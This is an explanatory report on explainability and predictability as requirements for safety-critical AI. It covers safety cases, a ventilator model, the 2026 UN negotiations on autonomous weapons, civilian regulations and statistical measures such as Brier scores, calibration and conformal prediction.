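# Explainability and predictability as joint requirements for safety-critical AI

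## What do explainability, predictability and a safety case mean?

Regulators, engineers and states want artificial intelligence (AI) to be explainable and predictable when its mistakes can hurt people. A system is explainable to the degree that someone can give the reasons for its behaviour in a form people understand. It is predictable to the degree that someone can anticipate its behaviour, or whether that behaviour will be safe and correct. Both properties matter most in safety-critical systems, whose failure could kill or injure people or do serious damage. *Assuring AI safety* (Kaas and Habli, 2024) says such systems are found especially in healthcare, defence, aviation and the petrochemical industry. It limits "safety" to unintended harm and treats malicious harm as a matter of security. Before a safety-critical system goes into use, its makers often have to write a safety case, which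 is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting.

*The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Jia, McDermid and colleagues, 2022) studies a model for intensive care. Patients who cannot breathe unaided are connected to a ventilator by a tube in the windpipe, which a clinician must eventually remove, a step called extubation. The model uses 25 facts about a patient, including heart rate, sedation level and ventilator settings, to estimate whether the patient will be ready for extubation within the next hour. Its output is a number between 0 and 1, and anything above 0.5 means that ventilation should continue. The hazard is extubation at the wrong time. If the tube comes out too early, staff may have to put it back, sometimes urgently, while removing it too late causes needless discomfort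 and prolongs the risk of complications such as pneumonia.

### Why there is no specification to inspect

*Artificial intelligence explainability* (McDermid, Jia and colleagues, 2021) describes how engineers usually develop conventional safety-critical software. They start with requirements, then design the software, write the code, and test the individual parts as they join them into a whole, carrying the safety requirements through every stage. For example, a ventilator adviser built this way might be required never to advise extubation while the patient is deeply sedated. A reviewer could find the lines of code that carry out this rule, read them, and run tests aimed at exactly those lines. Engineers call this verification, which means confirming that a system meets its stated requirements. They distinguish it from validation, which means checking whether those requirements were right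 for the intended use.

With a trained neural network, nobody writes the rule. The network is a long chain of arithmetic: it multiplies the input numbers by other numbers, called weights, adds up the results, passes them through simple functions, and repeats this over many layers. Developers choose the layout of the arithmetic. They do not choose the weights. An algorithm finds those by reducing the average error over past examples:

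$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(z_i, \theta)$$

Here $\theta$ is all the weights, $z_i$ is one of the $n$ training examples (a patient's record and the correct answer), and $L$ is the loss, a number that grows as the model's output moves away from that answer.

This formula is about as close as the model comes to having a specification. It rewards small average errors across $n$ records, but contains no rule about sedation or about patients unlike those in the records. An auditor can print out every weight, but there is no requirement to trace each one back to. McDermid and colleagues add that a model's structure may not match the features a human would use, so it would be hard to interpret even if someone could inspect it. They mention image classifiers that mislabel an object after someone adds noise too faint for a person to see. *A Structured Approach to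 Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the difference as one of timing, since developers discover what a model can do after training it, whereas conventional engineers define what a system can do beforehand.

The lack of readable rules would matter less if testers could compare a system's outputs with agreed right answers, but in medicine they often can't. Jia and colleagues note that developers tend to use human performance as the standard instead, although it varies between clinicians and even for the same clinician over time, and clinicians may disagree about the best treatment.

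### Predictability

The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission (ISO/IEC) set out a common vocabulary for AI in standard 22989, *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022). The standard covers reliability, explainability and predictability in separate clauses under trustworthiness. It defines predictability as the property of an AI system that enables stakeholders to make reliable assumptions about its output. Because the definition refers to stakeholders, predictability depends on the observer. A developer who has watched a model for a year may foresee outputs that surprise a nurse on a first night shift. Predictability also comes in degrees. *Predictability and Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)*, from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), a think tank, reserves absolute predictability for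 the laws of physics and treats everything else as a matter of probability.

People often mean something narrower by predictability. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) asked 20 online workers what it means to feel able to predict how an AI system behaves, and one replied that a given input "should always produce the same output". This property is called determinism, and a system can have it and still be hard to predict. Given the same starting value, a computer's random-number generator produces the same digits every time, yet almost nobody could guess the next one. A ventilator model can be just as repeatable and still leave a nurse with no idea what figure will appear for the next patient. One of the practitioners quoted in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) also wanted a slight change in the input to change the output only slightly. Determinism does not ensure this, since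 faint noise can cause even a deterministic classifier to misclassify images.

*Liability regimes in the age of AI* (2022) finds unpredictability in static systems too, although it observes that people tend to associate it with systems that keep learning in use. Some models also carry an internal state from one input to the next, so the same input can produce different outputs at different times without any randomness. Conversely, a random process can be predictable in aggregate. No one can predict a single throw of a fair die, but the share of sixes in a million throws is easy to forecast.

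Reliability concerns how often a system fails. The Bureau of Indian Standards describes it as an estimate of confidence that a system will work without failure for a specified period. A smoke alarm with no battery is completely unreliable, but we can predict that it won't sound in a fire. *Artificial Intelligence Nomenclature Identified From Delphi Study on Key Issues* (2022) distinguishes reliability from predictability because failure can itself be predictable.

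In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) define predictability differently, as whether an agent's stated confidence matches its actual success. Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks by taking actions such as changing code or managing a database. The paper counts predictability as one of four parts of reliability, alongside consistency, robustness and safety. The disagreement is more about vocabulary than substance. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues also want failures that people can expect, and would accept somewhat more failures to get them. That trade must have a limit, since many expected injuries are worse than one unexpected injury, but it explains why a low failure rate alone does not satisfy a safety engineer.

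Accuracy, the share of outputs that are correct, also hides this difference. Two ventilator models could each be right for 90 patients out of 100, with the first wrong only for the ten patients who have a particular lung disease and the second wrong for ten patients with nothing in common. A hospital can use the first model safely by not using it for patients with that disease, but with the second, staff have to doubt all 100 recommendations. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* calls the second situation the "8 out of 10 correct" problem, in which most outputs are right but nobody can tell which ones are wrong.

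In the ventilator example, staff need to foresee whether the model's output will be right, not what it will be. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) accordingly defines predictability as the extent to which people can anticipate "validity indicators", which are measurable outcomes such as performance and safety. People can sometimes predict whether a system will perform well without being able to predict its output, or the reverse. A spectator cannot name the next move of a strong chess program but can be nearly certain that it will beat an amateur. A nurse may learn that the ventilator model always advises waiting when a patient is sedated, and so predict its advice every time, without knowing whether waiting is right for a particular patient. A safety case depends mainly on predicting whether the system will be safe, while predicting its output matters more to people who have to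 act alongside it, such as a driver deciding whether to take the wheel.

### Explainability

Writers use "explainability" in two senses, and *Liability regimes in the age of AI* gives both. The term can mean a feature of a system that non-experts can understand, or the methods that make a system's results understandable. These senses correspond to two ways of getting an explanation.

Developers can build an inherently interpretable model, one simple enough that its own workings serve as the explanation. For example, a hypothetical ventilator adviser might have three rules: if the patient is sedated, continue ventilation; if the patient is alert but needs more than 50% oxygen, continue ventilation; otherwise, advise extubation. Anyone who reads the rules can say why the adviser gave its advice and work out what it will advise for the next patient. The second ability is called simulatability,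 which is how well a person can predict a model's output on a new input, with or without an explanation. Short decision trees and simple weighted sums of the inputs are also inherently interpretable, but they lose this advantage as they grow. Jia and colleagues warn that even these models become hard to interpret when the inputs are too many, or too different in kind, for a person to take in.

The other way is to train an opaque model and then use a separate method to produce a post-hoc explanation. The ventilator network needs this kind of explanation. A feature attribution scores each input by its share in the output, so a clinician might see that the sedation level counted for a lot and the patient's age for almost nothing. A counterfactual explanation names a change to the input that would have changed the output, such as a lower oxygen setting. Because the method is separate from the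 model, its explanation may be wrong. An explanation's faithfulness is how accurately it describes what the model computed. Faithfulness is hardly a concern for the three-rule adviser, because the rules are the model. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that interpretable models come with more accurate explanations, and that some researchers would allow only these models in safety-critical work. They take a milder position and recommend the interpretable model when it performs about as well as the opaque one.

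Explanations can also be local, covering a single output, or global, covering the whole model. A local explanation may be enough for a clinician who wants to know why the model advises waiting for a particular patient. A regulator deciding whether to approve the model needs to know what it relies on in general. Inferring one kind of explanation from the other is risky, because a patient's oxygen level may determine the advice in one case and barely affect it in the next.

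Asking for "reasons" is also ambiguous. McDermid and colleagues point out that explanation methods can describe how a prediction came about but cannot justify it. If a model weighs sedation heavily in a prediction, it does so because that reduced the error during training. The people who chose the data and approved the model have to answer for whether a hospital ought to rely on that weighting.

### Safety cases

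Safety cases grew partly out of frustration with prescriptive rules. Kaas and Habli describe how regulators in industries such as nuclear power and the railways used to set fixed technical standards, often after an accident, and manufacturers came to focus on meeting the standards and less on understanding their own risks. A safety case requires the manufacturer to explain why the system is safe and to let others challenge the reasoning.

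Lee and colleagues break a safety case into three components. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the model's advice on extubation is timely for patients in this hospital". Evidence is material that establishes facts, such as the model's results on patient records that were not used to train it. The argument, which is easy to overlook, is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. Good results on those records support the claim only if the patients in them resemble this hospital's patients.

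Engineers often draw a safety case as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation, which has a fixed shape for each element. The table gives a simplified version of the fragment that Jia and colleagues drew for the ventilator model.

| Element | Shape | In the ventilator example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal (a claim) | Rectangle | The model meets its safety requirement |
| Context | Rounded box | The requirement: "prediction of readiness for extubation is timely" |
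| Strategy (how the goal divides) | Parallelogram | Argue over each phase of the model's development |
| Sub-goal | Rectangle | The model's performance is adequate |
| Solution (a pointer to evidence) | Circle | Test results |
| Sub-goal still without support | Rectangle with a diamond | The training data are complete, accurate, balanced and relevant |

Lines run down from the top goal through the strategy to the sub-goals, and each finished branch ends in a circle. The diamond is especially useful to a sceptical reader because it marks a point that the makers admit they have not yet argued. In this fragment it sits under the quality of the data, on which the test results depend.

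The top claim holds only within an operating envelope, the set of conditions in which the makers claim the system is safe. If a model was tested on adults in one city's hospitals, the claim does not cover children. The claim can also fail because of distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in which developers trained and tested a model and those in which people use it. Jia and colleagues call such mismatches "not uncommon" between hospitals. A reviewer who suspects one has found a defeater, a reason to doubt a claim, an inference or a piece of evidence in the case. The makers must then answer it, narrow the envelope or withdraw the claim.

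Kaas and Habli treat the conclusion of even a good safety case as fallible knowledge, justified but open to correction. They also separate the facts in the case from the standard those facts have to meet. Engineers can measure whether a lift's cables are a hundred times stronger than the load requires, but whether the cables ought to be a thousand times stronger is a value judgement. Someone has to make that judgement before "safe" in the top claim has a definite meaning.

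In the classical safety case method, according to Lee and colleagues, the same inputs produce the same outputs, engineers understand how the components behave, and the case stays largely settled until the next design change. They acknowledge that safety engineers have long dealt with probabilities, human operators and gradual drift, but modern AI adds some harder problems. For example, many applications run on another company's language model, which that company may update without notice, so that the safety case no longer describes the system in use.

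## Who asks for both, and what reasons do they give?

Holland Michel (2020) says in *The Black Box, Unlocked* that AI should behave as people expect, and do so "for intelligible reasons". The study, written for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), deals with military AI and uses "understandability" for roughly what other writers call explainability. Holland Michel asks how much predictability and understandability a weapon needs in a given use, and how anyone could be sure that the weapon has them.

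A system can meet one of these requirements and fail the other. For example, a target-recognition system might identify military trucks correctly in every trial only because every truck carried the same kind of radio aerial. The testers would see the behaviour they expected, but they would not accept the reason for it. In use, the system could mistake a television crew's van for a military truck because it had an aerial on the roof, putting the crew in danger.

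### Four words in a text on autonomous weapons

States argued for much of 2026 over whether an international text should require both explainability and predictability. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons is a treaty with 128 member states that restricts weapons such as mines and incendiaries. Between 2024 and 2026, its Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (the GGE on LAWS) drafted "elements" for a possible future agreement. The *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), a working draft, describes these weapons as combinations of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention.

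The draft report of July 2026 contained a clause requiring predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) defended this clause in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). Another paragraph of the draft prohibited the use of autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit. In the ICRC's view, the two provisions together put into practice the existing ban on indiscriminate weapons and attacks in international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict.

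In August the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, suggested removing the word "adequately" before "predictable and reliable" and extending predictability from the weapon's operation to its effects. Effects are harder to predict than operation. A commander may know that a weapon will strike any vehicle matching a certain radar profile inside a certain square kilometre, but the effects also depend on whether a bus has pulled up beside that vehicle.

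In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the debate on the morning of 2 September, Pakistan gave the fullest argument for keeping all four words: predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. The draft required people to judge from a weapon's anticipated effects that using it would comply with humanitarian law. Pakistan's delegate said they could do so only if they could anticipate the weapon's behaviour (predictability) and it then behaved that way consistently (reliability). The draft also called for individual accountability and effective investigation, which the delegate argued are impossible after the event unless traceability and explainability are already built into the weapon. Brazil grouped the words in the same way, linking predictability and reliability to the duty to anticipate and limit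 effects, and explainability and traceability to accountability.

The opponents objected for different reasons. Russia's delegate said nobody had made clear what the terms meant or how states would apply them, and offered to work on definitions. The United States argued that humanitarian law contains no abstract requirement to understand a weapon. It proposed that states use testing to assess reliability, so that a weapon's capabilities, limitations and anticipated effects "can be understood" and the weapon used lawfully. Israel objected in particular to requiring predictable effects. Its delegate said that the law requires reasonable efforts to assess expected collateral damage from the information available beforehand, and that the unexpected often happens on a battlefield.

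Israel's point counts against a demand for certainty, but less against a demand for predictability in the ordinary sense, which comes in degrees. Israel itself was willing to accept a "sufficiently" predictable weapon. In the United Nations transcript of the afternoon session, a speaker for Utrecht University and the Asia Pacific Institute for Law and Security conceded that humanitarian law never lists predictability as a separate requirement, but argued that the law depends on it. Commanders have to take precautions and weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage, and they can do neither without some ability to foresee what an attack will do.

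Many delegations wanted a qualifier of that kind. Türkiye called absolute predictability unrealistic for learning systems and said that the clause, read literally, required a guarantee nobody could give for any complex system. France thought total explainability might not always be possible or necessary. Australia, Singapore and Japan also supported "adequately" or a similar word. Such a word is weak because each state can decide for itself what is adequate. Australia's delegate proposed testing whether a weapon is predictable and explainable enough to inform human judgement and to keep its functioning and effects within the law. This test sets no numerical threshold, but it gives a reviewer something to check.

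Explainability had less support than predictability. India was willing to work with "predictable" and "reliable" but had reservations about "explainable" and "traceable". It said these two terms had no common interpretation and unclear consequences for weapon design. Israel wanted to delete them. Ukraine endorsed predictability and reliability as "ordinary common sense", since any responsible user would want them, and did not mention explainability or traceability. Mexico and Peru supported the wider list, and Mexico called the added terms a foundation for meaningful human control and accountability.

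The United Kingdom wanted to keep "explainable" and have it cover "traceable" as well. Its delegate noted that traceability, as a technical term, usually means being able to reconstruct a system's life cycle, the origins of its data and the logic behind its outputs, so it overlaps heavily with explainability. The UK also asked that the system be explainable to the people who make decisions about its development and use.

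### What the states adopted

The chair circulated a revised draft on 3 September. That morning, according to the United Nations transcript, he said he had clarified what the disputed concepts meant in this context. He had also changed the clause's opening so that states would have to ensure only that the weapon could be understood, not that people understood it, which he thought difficult to guarantee. That afternoon, according to the United Nations transcript, Chile regretted that explainability was no longer on a par with "predictable", "reliable" and "traceable". Peru listed those three properties among the requirements it valued in the new draft, but not explainability.

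More changes followed. According to the United Nations transcript for Friday 4 September, the chair "stopped the clock", a diplomatic device for letting a meeting run past its deadline, and called the delegates back for half past seven that evening. The group then adopted its report by consensus. The official date is 4 September, although The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) dates the agreement to Saturday.

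The drafts are a poor guide to the adopted wording. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists the final report as a separate document from the drafts of 7 July and 3 September. According to the United Nations' transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, the chair presented the report to a preparatory committee the following week and said its risk-mitigation measures rest on a requirement that the use and anticipated effects of these weapons "can be understood". He did not name any of the four properties. Austria complained at the same session that a few delegations had introduced last-minute changes, some of them fundamental, and that important paragraphs were gone. A general requirement of understandability therefore survived, in words close to those the United States had proposed. The chair's summary does not show whether "predictable",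 "reliable" or "traceable" also survived, so the July clause cannot be cited as agreed language.

The elements are not binding. Before their adoption, Türkiye stated for the record that they create no new legal obligations. Jurist reported that the convention's Review Conference failed in November to agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, with the United States and Russia among the opponents. The conference gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to develop an instrument and postponed deciding whether it will be binding.

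### Civilian rules

Civilian regulators have mostly avoided the problem that troubled the diplomats, because they tend to tie explainability to a particular purpose. The clearest example is the European Union's AI Act. Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system can understand its capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, override that output and stop the system. A provider could satisfy both articles without fully explaining how a neural network reached each result.

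These articles cover much of what predictability involves, though the word does not appear in their headings. Article 13 requires the provider's instructions to state the system's accuracy and the foreseeable circumstances that could reduce it or create risks. Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and consistent performance in these respects throughout the system's life. The Act goes further on explanation in Article 86, which entitles people to an explanation of the system's role in certain decisions that significantly affect them. This right does little to establish beforehand that a system is safe.

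Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Articles 13 to 15 were to apply from 2 August 2026 to the high-risk uses it lists, such as recruitment and critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2027 to AI built into products already under EU safety law, such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. The Act exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes, so it does not cover the weapons discussed in Geneva.

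In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks for explanations of how a system produces its results that are understandable, reliable and relevant to the user, with a suitable level of detail and at a suitable time. EASA treats the explanations that crews need in operation separately from those that engineers and investigators need, because a pilot deciding whether to follow a suggested diversion may have seconds, while an accident investigator may have months. For predictability, it relies on what it calls learning assurance, which includes evidence that a model will perform on new data within defined operating conditions. EASA began consulting on more formal specifications in November 2025.

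In December 2024, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, a voluntary specification for carmakers. It calls for an assurance argument, much like a safety case, that the remaining risk from errors in a vehicle's AI is acceptably low. Explanations can serve as evidence in that argument, but a manufacturer with strong evidence of other kinds could rely on them very little, so the specification at most implies a need for explainability.

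Medical-device guidance is even more permissive. In joint transparency principles issued in 2024, the regulators of the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom ask makers to communicate a device's intended use, development and performance, and its logic "when available", to the people who need the information. They thus accept that some devices' logic won't be available. American law also uses explainability to help decide what counts as a device. Some software that advises clinicians falls outside device regulation if, among other conditions, the clinician can independently review the basis for its recommendations and need not rely mainly on them. Legislators in effect let a clinician's check replace the regulator's, which is reasonable only if clinicians can carry it out.

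| Rule | Does it require explainability? | Whom the explanation serves | What it asks for in place of predictability |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 13–15 | For a purpose: interpreting and overseeing output | Organisations using the system and their overseers | Stated accuracy, foreseeable risks, consistent performance |
| EASA guidance | For a purpose, matched to the user | Crews, engineers, investigators | Evidence of performance on unseen data within defined conditions |
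| ISO/PAS 8800 | Only by implication | Engineers and assessors | An argument that remaining risk is acceptable |
| Joint medical-device principles | Only where the logic is available | Clinicians, patients and others who need it | Information about performance and intended use |
| July 2026 weapons draft | Outright, on the ICRC's reading | Users and investigators, on Pakistan's argument | Predictability itself, by name |

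The only text in this group to demand explainability outright was therefore a draft, and its authors retreated from that wording within two months.

### Approval, control and investigation

People ask for explainability and predictability for different purposes and at different times. A regulator or military lawyer has to decide whether to approve a system before anyone uses it. An operator has to keep it under control while it runs, and an investigator has to find out what went wrong after it has hurt someone.

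Approval depends mainly on predictability, because the reviewer is forecasting cases that haven't happened yet. This is why delegates in Geneva argued so long over the word "realistic" in the paragraph on testing. Mexico wanted tests under conditions that reflect the unpredictability of real combat. Utrecht University's speaker warned that deleting "variable" before "environments" would let a state test a weapon in a narrow range of settings that did not match its actual use. The United Kingdom thought simulations unnecessary where other evidence could establish how a weapon was expected to perform. None of these arguments depended on whether anyone could explain the weapon's choices. An explanation can still help a reviewer by exposing a bad reason behind good results, such as the aerial on the truck, but the reviewer then has to work out how often that reason will cause errors.

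Approval gets harder when developers change the system. The August text called for a new legal review when a modification had a "substantial impact" on how a weapon finds and attacks targets. New Zealand pointed out that a state might need to carry out a review just to learn whether the impact was substantial. This is especially difficult with a neural network, because retraining doesn't produce an edited rule that a reviewer can read. An explanation could help by indicating whether the new version relies on the same features as the old one. France later listed legal reviews of modified systems among the points missing from the adopted report.

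During use, an operator needs to anticipate the system's behaviour early enough to intervene. Explanations are one way to help, and Article 14 of the AI Act mentions interpretation tools with this in mind, though whether they help operators in practice is an empirical question. Limiting the conditions in which the system operates can also provide control, without explaining anything. The weapons draft included limits on types of target, duration, geographical area and scale of operations. An opaque weapon that can attack only warships, for ten minutes, in a stretch of sea that commanders know to be free of civilian vessels, may have quite predictable effects, but the same weapon on a coastal road would not. Such limits make a system less useful, since the situations in which a commander most wants autonomy may be the ones that no simple limit makes safe.

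The case for explainability is strongest in investigations, though investigators need records first. Utrecht University's speaker judged traceability the least represented of the four concepts elsewhere in the draft, and proposed a sentence asking states to keep records, such as operational logs, sufficient to recount and review how a weapon functioned. Suppose the weapon from the earlier example destroys the television van. The log might show the time, the place, the camera image and the label "military truck". If the place was outside the authorised area, investigators may have their answer without any account of the network's reasoning.

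If everyone stayed within the limits, the log is not enough. Investigators also need to know why the system mistook a van for a truck, because the answer helps establish whether the fault lay in the training data, the testing or the decision to approve. Bangladesh's delegate said that when nobody can attribute the fault, there is no responsibility, and the law loses its power to deter. The delegate added that commanders and programmers should not be automatically liable, and that the established principles of criminal responsibility should continue to apply.

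That qualification complicates the division that Pakistan and Brazil proposed. Predictability still matters after an attack, because blame often depends on what a person knew or should have known. An investigator has to ask whether the testers could have foreseen that the system would attack vans with aerials. Explanation can also help prevent further errors, because once investigators learn that the aerial caused the error, they can warn every unit using the same weapon about other vehicles it is likely to mistake for targets.

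## How can the predictability of an AI system be measured?

When an investigator asks whether a failure was foreseeable, the answer depends on who was forecasting and what they had to work with. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* builds both into its formal definition. It asks how well the best predictor from a stated family, working within a stated budget of data, time or computing power, could forecast whether the system will succeed. The forecasting error that even this predictor cannot remove is the system's unpredictability, written $\mathbb{Q}$:

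$$\mathbb{Q} = \min_{g \in \mathcal{F}_b} \; \mathbb{E}_{(i,s,u) \sim \mathcal{E}} \Big[ S\big(g(i,s,u),\, v\big) \Big]$$

- $i$ is one instance of the task, such as a single car journey, $s$ is the system and $u$ is the user.
- $\mathcal{E}$ is the distribution of these combinations, meaning how often each kind of journey, system and user comes up.
- $v$ is the outcome on one occasion. In the simplest case, 1 is a success and 0 a failure.
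- $g$ is a predictor, and $g(i,s,u)$ is its estimate of the probability of success in that case.
- $\mathcal{F}_b$ is the family of predictors allowed under the budget $b$.
- $S$ is a scoring rule, which penalises the gap between the forecast and the outcome.
- $\mathbb{E}$ averages the penalty over all the cases, and $\min$ selects the predictor with the lowest average.

This simplified version applies to a system with no memory of earlier uses. A longer version accounts for the whole history of use.

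A common choice for $S$ is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome. A forecast of 0.9 receives a penalty of 0.01 if the system succeeds and 0.81 if it fails. If the true chance of success is $q$ and the forecast is $f$, the expected penalty is $q(1-f)^2 + (1-q)f^2$. This is lowest when $f = q$, so forecasters cannot improve their expected score by exaggerating. The minimum is $q(1-q)$, so even a perfect forecaster averages 0.21 on a biased coin that lands heads 70% of the time. Statisticians call this irreducible part aleatoric uncertainty. The rest, epistemic uncertainty, comes from missing information or a weak predictor, so more work can reduce it.

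### Two cars that succeed on 62.5% of trips

The paper illustrates the definition with six imaginary self-driving cars. Each succeeds on 62.5% of its journeys, but their failures fall in different places on a grid of "windingness" and "fogginess". A simplified version uses two cars and 1,000 journeys.

The first car completes all 625 journeys on roads below a certain level of windingness and fails on all 375 above it. A one-variable rule that predicts success below that level and failure above it is right every time, so its Brier score is 0.

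The second car, which I'll call the erratic car, also fails 375 times, but its failures are unrelated to windingness, fog or anything else the predictor can use.

The best forecast is then 0.625 for every journey. Its squared error is $0.375^2$, or about 0.141, for each success and $0.625^2$, or about 0.391, for each failure. The average squared error is 0.625 × 0.375, or about 0.234.

The erratic car's score depends on both the car and the predictor. If the car fails whenever a low sun shines into its camera, a predictor that includes the sun's angle could bring the score down to 0. Testers also train their predictor on limited data, so they may miss the best one in the family. Their measured score is therefore a rough upper limit on the car's unpredictability, and they can't tell from it how much lower the true figure is.

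A low score does not prove that a system works well, because a car that crashes on every journey also scores 0. The paper therefore weighs predictability against the success rate. In the Animal-AI Olympics, a competition for agents that navigate a virtual arena, the entrant Sparklemotion was more accurate than another entrant, Juohmaru, but much harder to predict. The paper suggests that Juohmaru could be the better choice.

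The 2026 journal version of *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* also uses a simpler measure, the share of cases in which a predictor correctly anticipates success or failure. Its example is a system that sends each customer complaint to one of five departments at random, and it puts both the system's success rate and its predictability at 0.20. The predictability figure looks like a mistake, since a predictor that always forecast failure would be right 80% of the time. Such a predictor would be of little use, however, because it would make the same forecast for every complaint.

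### Deriving an operating envelope

The framework defines a "validity envelope" as the largest part of $\mathcal{E}$ for which the predicted success rate is at least $\omega$ and the average forecasting error is at most $\sigma$. The second condition is necessary because the predictor itself estimates the success rate. An overoptimistic predictor could rate every road as safe, but its average error would then exceed $\sigma$.

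Suppose a safety engineer sets $\omega$ at 0.99 and $\sigma$ at 0.01. For the first car, the envelope is every road below the critical windingness, where the car made 625 journeys without a failure. A driver can check a road's windingness on a map before setting off. The erratic car will still fail on about 37.5% of journeys, whether the engineer selects roads by windingness, fog or both. It has no envelope until someone repairs it or finds an input that separates the successful journeys from the failed ones.

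Both conditions concern averages, which can hide dangerous situations. A car that succeeds on 99% of journeys within its envelope might fail every time it crosses one particular bridge. Engineers have to look for such situations separately, and testing may never reveal the rarest ones.

The boundary between a system's successes and failures seldom falls at a single value of one feature, so testers can instead let the system act only when its predicted chance of success exceeds a threshold. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* describes a test of this approach in which GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, was asked to convert data into a standard format. Rejecting every case with a predicted chance of success below 1% avoided 46% of the failures and lost only 1.5% of the correct answers. GPT-3 was correct in 55.2% of all cases and 69.2% of the accepted ones.

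That is still far too low for safety-critical use. A stricter threshold would remove more failures, but also more correct answers, and how much that matters depends on the setting. A clinician can decide about extubation without the ventilator model's advice, but a car that stops driving itself halfway round a bend creates a new hazard.

### People, the system itself or a separate model

Three kinds of predictor can supply these forecasts. One is people, who can consider circumstances that no test log records and can decide against using a system before it runs. But they are often poor at predicting where language models will fail, even though their ratings of a question's difficulty are a good guide to those failures.

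The system's own confidence is the easiest forecast to obtain. Many classifiers produce a probability with each output, and users can prompt a language model to state its confidence. In the GPT-3 test, the models' own confidence had Brier scores between 0.096 and 0.122, slightly better than the 0.125 to 0.144 of a separate predictor. But the testers had to run GPT-3 to get its confidence, whereas the separate predictor could reject a case before GPT-3 ran. Later training can also damage a model's calibration, as OpenAI found when it trained GPT-4 on human preferences. Relying on confidence can also be unsafe, because the flaw that causes an error may make the system confident in that error. For example, a classifier that uses radio aerials to identify military trucks could label a television van a military truck with high confidence.

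The remaining option is an assessor, a separate model trained on the results of past tests. It can forecast any outcome that testers recorded, including safety, and can learn from the failures of other systems. In the Animal-AI competition, forecasting the most common outcome for every task gave a Brier score of 0.453, and using the overall success rate gave 0.248. Using each agent's own success rate reduced the score to 0.176. An assessor that also used the reward's size, distance and position reached 0.154. Most of the improvement over the overall success rate came from knowing which agent was attempting the task.

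### Calibration and discrimination

A forecaster is well calibrated if things given an 80% chance happen about 80% of the time. To check this, testers sort forecasts into bins by confidence, compare the average confidence in each bin with the actual success rate, and average the gaps:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\lvert \bar{y}_b - \bar{c}_b \rvert$$

Here ECE is the expected calibration error, $B$ is the number of bins, $N$ is the total number of forecasts, $n_b$ is the number in bin $b$, $\bar{y}_b$ is the success rate in that bin and $\bar{c}_b$ is the average confidence. If a ventilator model is 90% confident about each of 100 patients and right about 75 of them, the gap between confidence and success rate for that bin is 0.15.

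The gap between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy can be large. Scale AI tested OpenAI models on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. The December 2024 version of o1 answered 8% correctly with an average stated confidence of 93%. Its successor, o3, answered about 20% correctly with an average confidence of 55%, so it was clearly better calibrated but still far too confident.

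Forecasts need calibration and also discrimination, the ability to give successes higher confidence than failures. For the erratic car, a forecast of 62.5% for every journey is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't help a passenger choose which journeys to take. The usual measure of discrimination is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen success received higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

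The Brier score reflects both properties. The Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results* divides it into the inherent uncertainty of the task, resolution (another name for discrimination in this sense) and calibration. In the standard formula, the score equals uncertainty minus resolution plus calibration error. For both cars, uncertainty is 0.234 and calibration error is 0. Resolution is 0.234 for the rule about winding roads and 0 for the constant forecast for the erratic car, so their Brier scores are 0 and 0.234, respectively.

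### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed, turns a model's uncertain output into a set of possible answers with a guaranteed rate of coverage. Suppose a hospital wants a diagnostic classifier to give a set that contains the right diagnosis for at least 90% of patients. It could proceed as follows:

1. Set aside 99 patients with known diagnoses whom the developers did not use in training.
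2. For each one, compute a "strangeness" score: 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the correct diagnosis.
3. Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest as the cutoff.
4. For a new patient, list every diagnosis whose score is no higher than the cutoff.

The guarantee holds because, if the new patient is no different in kind from the other 99, the score for that patient's true diagnosis is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 positions. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the list includes the true diagnosis. In general, with $n$ patients set aside and a permitted error rate of $\alpha$, the cutoff is the score in position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, where the brackets mean rounding up. The guarantee holds however opaque or inaccurate the classifier is, although a poor classifier produces long lists.

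The argument assumes exchangeability, which means that the order of the patients carries no information, so the new patient could equally well have been any of the others. Distribution shift breaks this assumption, so if the hospital buys a new scanner or begins to admit children, the argument no longer supports the 90% figure.

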